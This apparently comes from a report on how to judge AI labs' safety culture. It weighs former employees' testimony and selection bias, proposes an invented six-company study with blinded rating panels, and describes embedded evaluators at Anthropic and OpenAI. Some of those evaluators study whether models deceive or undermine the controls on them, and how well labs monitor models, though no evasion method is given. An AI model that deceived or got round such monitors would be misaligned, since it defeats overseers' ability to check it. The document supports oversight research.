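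Two current Anthropic researchers responded. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone and added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Their posts support Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe, but do not establish whether the company is acting irresponsibly.

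Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. But he gives the company a lot of credit for embedding outside evaluators, delaying a major training run and moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

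OpenAI and Anthropic dominate this record. Only two of the "Right to Warn" signatories had worked at Google DeepMind. Meta's best-known critic, former director Sarah Wynn-Williams, wrote a memoir about Facebook rather than AI safety, and an arbitration ruling bars her from promoting it. Transformer reports that at a London event in 2025 she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned to Meta.

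Some former employees defend their old employer. Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-lead, left OpenAI in the same week. Goldman and Kahn report that he wrote in his farewell post that he was confident the company could make artificial general intelligence safe and good for people. OpenAI's exit terms still tied equity to silence then, so outsiders can't easily tell how much weight to give a friendly farewell. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. He and Leike could both be right, since well-meaning people can work under priorities that push safety aside.

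### What limits a leaver's judgement

| Limit | How it can affect a rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Team | People know their own team best | Coxon worked on pretraining and may have seen little of how launches get approval |
| Leaving date | The company may have changed since | Leike's direct knowledge of OpenAI ends in May 2024 |
| Legal terms | They can suppress criticism or details | Wynn-Williams can't promote her book |
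| Equity | Criticism could cost the rater money | Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million |
| New employer or cause | It may reward criticism of the old one | Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, later in May 2024 |
| Reason for leaving | A dispute can colour everything else | OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about why |

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign makes his testimony more credible, because someone who criticises a company while standing to lose money by it is probably sincere, but it doesn't make him better informed about teams he never worked in. When Fortune (2024) asked him about a run of departures from OpenAI, he could not say why each person had left.

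Time outside a company can also change a person's view of it. After leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, safety researchers and journalists, and was surprised by how much his perspective shifted. He may now see Anthropic more clearly, since he thinks he underestimated his motivated reasoning while he worked there. But his rating would also partly reflect what those people told him. An interviewer should therefore ask former employees what they thought in their last month, and then what they think now.

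### Who leaves, who speaks and who gets heard

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 have serious concerns about safety. Over two years, 30 of those 100 leave, and so do 70 of the other 900. People with serious concerns were 10% of the staff but are 30% of the 100 leavers.

Suppose that 20% of the 30 concerned leavers and 2% of the other 70 speak publicly. On average, 30 × 0.2 = 6 concerned leavers and 70 × 0.02 = 1.4 others would speak. The share of speakers reporting concerns would then be 6/7.4, or 81%.

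If legal terms cut the first rate from 20% to 5%, only 1.5 concerned leavers speak on average, and the share falls to 1.5/2.9, or 52%, even though the culture has not changed. The last row shows that a real improvement in culture could look almost the same.

| Situation | Concerned leavers (of 100) | Concerned voices | Other voices | Share reporting concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 6 | 1.4 | 81% |
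| Stricter legal terms | 30 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Better culture, original terms | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 53% |

The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds of concern among voices = odds of concern among leavers × *k*

where *k* is how many times as likely concerned leavers are to speak as the others. In the original case the odds among leavers are 30/70 and *k* is 10. A researcher who heard only the public voices would know the 81% but not *k*. If *k* were 5, the true share of concerned leavers would be 46%, and if it were 20, the share would be 18%.

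Changes over time have the same problem. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms in 2024, which probably made it less risky for former employees to criticize the company. More public critics since then could mean that its culture got worse, that former employees feel freer to talk, or that the company now has more employees who could leave. Comparing labs is just as hard. Zarkesh notes that not many people leave Anthropic, so a small number of critics there could be due to how few people have left.

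Former employees' posts also receive very different amounts of attention. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's "nearly identical" post in 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Fortune (2026). Sharma's reached about a million in two days. An expert who rates labs from memory will probably give Coxon far more weight than Sharma, for reasons that have little to do with what either knew.

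### Counting the same resignation twice

A culture instrument may count resignations by safety staff as a warning sign. If the researcher then recruits those same people to rate the company, the resignations affect both the instrument's score and the ratings used to test it, which is directly circular.

Suppose two labs have equally good cultures, and five former employees rate each one. People who resigned in protest give their old lab 1 out of 4, and everyone else gives theirs 3. By chance, two people at the first lab could afford to quit in protest, and both join its panel. The first lab's average is (3 × 3 + 2 × 1)/5 = 2.2, while the second lab's is 3.0. The first lab also scores lower on the instrument because of the two resignations. The second lab therefore comes out ahead on both measures, even though the cultures are equally good.

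Removing the two critics from the panel would eliminate the overlap but might exclude the best-informed raters. It's usually better to keep them and recalculate the instrument's score without the resignation item. If the score then no longer agrees with the panel's ratings, the agreement came from that item. The researcher should also check for less obvious overlaps. For example, the AI Safety Index's evidence on OpenAI includes the "Right to Warn" campaign, and Stuart Russell, who sits on the Index's review panel, endorsed the campaign's letter.

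### A sounder way to use leavers

The remedy is to choose the former employees instead of waiting for them to come forward.

1. **List everyone who left.** The list should cover a fixed period, such as the past two years, and include people who left for a better salary or a new city. A company's personnel records would be the best source. Without them, a researcher can combine professional networking profiles with the names credited on papers and models, although that will miss some junior and non-technical staff. The researcher then draws a random sample from each team and reports how many people took part.

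2. **Interview them in confidence.** Each person should be able to get legal advice first and skip anything that would reveal trade secrets. The interviewer should record whether legal terms or equity limit their answers, because "I can't discuss that" is different from "that never happened".

3. **Ask everyone the same questions about dated events.** "Between January and June 2026, did anyone ask your team to shorten a safety test, and who decided what to do?" asks for something that a colleague or a document could confirm. General ratings can come at the end.

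4. **Find several informants per team.** If three people from one team describe the same delayed launch separately, a grudge is an unlikely explanation. They might still have agreed on a version over drinks, so the interviewer should ask whether they have discussed it. Three people from three teams can't check one another in this way, although they cover more of the company.

5. **Put the same questions to current staff.** Current employees know what has changed since the leavers went, and agreement between the two groups can't come from the experience of leaving. But current staff have more to lose. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about their concerns for fear of damage to their reputations, so a manager should not be in the room or see individual answers.

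Even in a proper sample, some former employees will not agree to talk. If 60 of 100 agree and 18 of them report serious concerns, the share among those interviewed is 30%, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 40 has concerns, to 58%, if all of them do. That range is wide, but it excludes the 81% estimate that public statements alone would have given. The researcher could narrow the range by trying harder to interview ten of the other 40, chosen at random.

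When a team is small, publishing enough detail for readers to check the ratings can reveal who gave them. If only two people left a lab's evaluation team last year, a published quotation could identify either of them. The researcher may have to publish results for larger groups and let an outside auditor inspect the team-level data.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's staff survey

Researchers can survey current staff across labs without the companies' cooperation. AIWI's 2026 survey, developed with Coventry University, is open to any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft AI. It has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension. AIWI asks about concerns that staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which disclosure channels exist. Participants can also book an interview.

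AIWI does not compare or rank companies, and it tells staff that they can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This removes one reason to exaggerate, but it also means the survey can't provide a ranking to test against a scorecard, particularly since staff don't have to name their employer. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

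An anonymous survey also has to keep out impostors. AIWI controls how people reach the survey, asks trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and looks for conflicting answers. It promises "no metadata collection" but describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee who notices the apparent contradiction might abandon the survey.

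Respondents will still be self-selected. If 10% of staff have serious concerns and they are three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, 25% of the answers will report serious concerns. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the October article attacking OpenAI's record, so employees who think the company is doing well may be especially reluctant to take part.

The survey could still show which barriers staff mention most often and supply tested wording for later studies. A researcher could put the same questions to random samples of former and current employees at each lab. If AIWI's volunteers reported far more fear of retaliation than the random samples did, the difference would roughly show how much self-selection had inflated the volunteers' answers.

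## Designing a study whose ratings do not reuse the instrument's evidence

A researcher needs to compare survey answers with something that the same news stories have not shaped. In this invented study, a team surveys staff at six AI companies called Maple, Oak, Pine, Rowan, Spruce and Willow. It then asks two panels of outsiders to rate the companies from different evidence. The public panel reads material that was public by the day the survey closed. The records panel reads internal documents written after that day, with the companies' names removed.

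1. In January, the team registers its claim and its predictions.
2. In February, staff answer the survey, and the team seals the scores.
3. From March to August, the companies carry on working and produce new records.
4. In September, an outside assessor at each company compiles a case file from those records, and staff take the survey again.
5. In October, both panels give their ratings.
6. In November, the team opens the sealed scores, compares them with the ratings and publishes everything.

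### Registering the claim and sealing the scores

The team claims that managers respond better to safety concerns at companies with higher survey scores. This is a claim about ranking, so the study can't show that any score is good enough.

The team predicts a Spearman's rho of at least 0.83 between the survey and the records panel. A random order of six companies would do that well about 3% of the time. The team also registers which questions make up the score and what it will do if a company drops out. If it didn't fix the questions in advance, it could try five sub-scores and report the best one. If the sub-scores were independent, at least one would reach 0.83 by chance about 14% of the time.

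Registration can't make up for having so few companies. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be respectable by the standards of other industries, the observed correlation would reach 0.83 only about one time in seven, so a result below 0.83 is weak evidence against the survey.

Sealing means storing a dated copy of the scores where nobody can change it. The team can use a public registry or publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone edits it. A file containing only six whole numbers from 0 to 100 has about a trillion possible versions, few enough for a computer to find the scores by trying them all until the fingerprint matches. The team should therefore add a long random string to the file before computing the code.

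Once the scores are sealed, the team can't adjust them to fit the ratings, and the scores can't influence raters who haven't seen them. But a team could seal ten versions and open only the one that best matches the ratings, so the registry has to show how many the team registered. Sealing also doesn't remove the effect of old reputations, because people who thought a company careless in February will probably still think so in October.

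### Dividing the evidence

The source-overlap table described earlier lists the evidence the survey shares with each panel. The records panel should share as little evidence with the survey as possible, and a small model shows why.

As before, let *C* be culture and *P* be reputation, and assume for simplicity that they are unrelated. The public panel's ratings are 0.3C + 0.8P plus error, and the records panel's are 0.6C + 0.1P plus error. One survey mostly measures reputation (0.3C + 0.8P), and another, the culture survey, mostly measures culture (0.7C + 0.2P). Each correlation is the sum of the products of the weights, so the culture survey and the records panel correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.44.

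| | Public panel | Records panel |
|---|---|---|
| Survey that mostly reflects reputation | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Survey that mostly reflects culture | 0.37 | 0.44 |

A researcher who had only the public panel would choose the worse survey.

The records panel's case file covers the same items at every company: what happened to each safety concern that staff logged, how long managers took to reply, which launches a safety lead objected to, and which tests ran shorter than planned. The file omits the number of concerns, because a high number may only mean that staff feel free to complain.

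Dividing the evidence between the instrument and the raters fails if one person can influence both halves. A manager who urges staff to answer the survey positively might also edit the log to make it look better. The records should therefore include some that are hard to change later, such as time-stamped test results.

### Who could open the records

The best candidates for compiling such files are embedded assessors, and two companies let some in during autumn 2026.

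Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). It reports that six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are normally off limits. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR can say what access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified.

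METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. For that project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October terms. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

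By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that gave Anthropic a full veto, though Anthropic removed nothing. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished version of the risk report persuaded these METR reviewers that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public information suggested. This is encouraging for the study, because the records panel adds something only if inside evidence can change a careful reader's mind.

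OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, the safety research group Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce and the company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. All four can publish, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further terms for their own assessments, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of METR's and Goodfire's.

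| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | A limit that would affect a culture study |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it another way |
| Transluce (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI approves its staff and its access requests, and it can't publish results on internal-only models |
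| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitoring of models | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

#### Whether any of this covers culture

None of these projects lists safety culture as a subject. They mostly concern model behaviour and safeguards, as does METR's work at Anthropic, which also covers incidents.

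The participants' own publications give reasons to look at culture. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company's procedures and norms, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour, often matter to risk as much as the model does. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees, assess how a company operates and check that it keeps its safety commitments.

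Anthropic's terms give outside assessors more freedom to talk to staff than OpenAI's do. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who object that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

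The rule on confirmation would be a serious obstacle. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that she is afraid to report problems to her manager. OpenAI is unlikely to certify that, and there may be no document proving it. Apollo Research could say publicly that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers would not learn what it was.

Raters with generous access to a lab still need the right method. METR's assessment of research speed drew on informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Slack normally shows who chose each emoji, so a poll like that would be useless for asking people whether they fear retaliation.

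#### How dependence could return

Splitting the evidence between the survey and the assessor may not make the ratings independent if each company picks the assessor, the topic and the files. Suppose one company, Rowan, has ten teams, two scoring 80 for culture and eight scoring 45, for an average of 52. All ten teams at another company, Spruce, score 65. If each company shows the assessor its best two teams, Rowan looks better by 15 points. If the companies also choose which teams take the survey, the survey and the records will both wrongly put Rowan ahead, although they share no documents. The researcher should draw the teams at random and record any that a company refuses to include.

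Choosing the assessors raises similar concerns. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, quoting METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that METR shares a research centre with some lab staff. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic asks that evaluators not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it pays Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

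Because of these ties, the assessor in a culture study should compile the file and leave the rating to people with no connection to the company. The ties don't make the assessors' findings wrong. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to disclose.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for doing the same thing at several companies at once. It assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, using non-public information from all four. The invented study needs that kind of common format because, if each assessor designed its own case file, apparent differences between companies could come from the assessors.

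#### What the auditing paper asks for

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, is more explicit that auditors should examine the organisation as well as its models, including its governance and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would also see how the company divides its computing power, which could settle complaints like Jan Leike's about his team's share at OpenAI.

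The paper's summary covers safety culture only briefly. It groups culture with governance as something that changes slowly and needs a deep assessment from time to time, whereas fast-changing systems need constant automated monitoring. It doesn't include questions for staff or signs of a good or bad culture, so an auditor would still need an instrument, and someone would need to test it.

The paper is more useful on dependence. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. The study could adopt all these rules for whoever compiles the case files.

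If safety culture changes little between February and August, the later records are a fair test of the February survey, but the team would have little change to detect in September.

### Recruiting and blinding the raters

The team recruits twelve raters, six for each panel. Some have assessed safety in other fields, as nuclear inspectors or hospital auditors, and others know how AI companies launch models. All of them fill in a disclosure form before the team assigns them to panels at random, separately within each profession. If the team put the AI specialists on one panel and the inspectors on the other, a difference between the panels' ratings could come from the raters' backgrounds instead of the evidence.

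The public panel sees the companies' names. Hiding them would be pointless because anyone who follows the news would recognise most of the stories, and because this panel is meant to show what ratings people give based on reputation and public facts.

An editor redacts the records panel's files so that raters can't tell which lab each one describes. The editor has to reword identifying details as well as delete names, because a reference to an independent trust that appoints directors would identify Anthropic. The editor might write "an outside body appoints some directors" instead. But too much rewriting removes evidence. If a file reduces a three-week argument about a launch to "staff raised a concern," raters have almost nothing to judge. The editor also must not know the survey scores, or they might unintentionally describe high-scoring labs more favorably.

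After scoring, each rater matches the six files to the six company names. Someone guessing at random gets one right on average, so six raters who were all guessing would get about six right out of 36. They would get eleven or more right about 4% of the time, so the team treats a total that high as evidence that the files reveal the companies' identities. It asks raters which details they recognised, fixes the files and gives them to new raters. If there is no time for that, it reports the results with and without the companies that raters recognised.

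The total can fail to reveal a single well-informed rater, because one person who recognised all six companies would raise the expected total only from six to 11. The team therefore also checks each rater separately. Someone guessing at random would get four or more of the six companies right only about 2% of the time.

A rater can guess the company correctly without a stray detail in the file, by judging that the file describes a careful company and then naming the one with the best reputation for care. That guess follows from the rating and doesn't affect it. The team can't be sure that a correct guess arose this way, so it treats correct guesses as a leak.

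Wrong guesses can also bias the ratings. A rater who mistakes Willow for a lab with a good reputation may rate it higher. The team should therefore check whether scores follow the reputation of the lab each rater thought they were rating.

Raters score all six companies on one question before moving on to the next, which makes it less likely that their overall impression of a company will determine all its scores. Otherwise they follow the elicitation procedure described earlier, including its calibration questions. The main comparison uses the scores they gave before the discussion, since one rater's guess about a company's identity could spread to the others.

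### Following one company over time

Comparing a company with its own past avoids much of the trouble with reputation. If a rating depends on culture with weight *a* and on reputation with weight *b*, then

change in rating = *a* × (change in culture) + *b* × (change in reputation) + change in error

A reputation that stays the same drops out, however strong it is.

Suppose Rowan announces in January that its safety lead can delay a launch from May onward. The team predicts that answers about stopping a launch will improve more at Rowan than at the other companies, but that satisfaction with pay won't. Between February and September, Rowan's score on the questions about stopping a launch rises by nine points, while the other five companies' scores rise by an average of two. The difference of seven points is the estimated effect of the new power.

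Rowan had a one-in-six chance of showing the largest rise of the six companies by luck, so one success proves little. If the team made a second such prediction about another company and was right again, the chance of getting both right by luck would be 1 in 36, or about 3%. A team can so build up evidence over several years without adding companies.

The team also gives a new group of raters two undated files from Rowan in random order, one from before May and one from after. The files leave out the new rule and cover only what happened to people's concerns. The raters say which file shows managers responding better. They can't use Rowan's reputation to decide, because both files come from Rowan.

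This comparison fails if reputation changes at the same time. Favourable press coverage of the new power might raise staff morale before the power had affected any launch. Different people may also answer the second survey. Giving each person a private code would let the team compare the same individuals in both surveys, but some staff would trust the survey less. Even a good result would show only that the survey can detect change at Rowan, not that it can rank the six companies.

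### Three possible results

The table shows three ways the February comparison could turn out. **All the numbers are invented.** The survey scores are the same in all three, and the panel columns give each company's rank.

| Company | Survey score (rank) | Shared evidence only: public panel | Shared evidence only: records panel | Separate evidence: public panel | Separate evidence: records panel | Disagreement: public panel | Disagreement: records panel |
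|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 82 (1) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Oak | 75 (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Pine | 69 (3) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rowan | 61 (4) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Spruce | 54 (5) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Willow | 47 (6) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ρ with the survey | | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Names guessed correctly, out of 36 | | Not blinded | 7 | Not blinded | 6 | Not blinded | 8 |

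Whatever the result, the team publishes the registered predictions, both panels' ratings, the guesses, and a list of what each company withheld or redacted. METR's statements about its access at Anthropic are a reasonable model for that list.

The survey agrees almost perfectly with the public panel, whose evidence it shares, and hardly at all with the records panel. The team can conclude that staff answers follow what is publicly known about the companies, and that the study found no support for the claim about managers. It can't conclude that the survey is worthless, because with six companies a rho of 0.09 has a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.78 to 0.84, and the records may have been poor. But nobody should cite the 0.94 as validation, as would probably have happened if the team had recruited only the public panel.

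The survey's ranking of the six companies has a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking that blinded raters made from later internal records. This is above the registered threshold of 0.83, and a random order would match this well about 2% of the time. The raters guessed the companies' names correctly no more often than chance would predict. The result supports using the survey to rank similar companies on how managers handle concerns, but not on parts of culture that the records left out, such as worries that nobody logged. A second study with new companies or a new period would be more useful than any further analysis of this one.

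The survey matches neither panel, but the panels match each other at 0.94. The survey may have failed, since two groups with different evidence reached nearly the same order. However, the companies control both their records and much of their publicity, so both panels could have seen the same flattering picture of Pine and Spruce. Oak is more puzzling, because its staff's ratings put it second and both panels put it fifth. Perhaps staff there were afraid to answer honestly, or the survey measured how much they like their colleagues. The team can conclude only that it has not validated the survey, and it should interview people at Oak, Pine and Spruce before anyone uses the scores.
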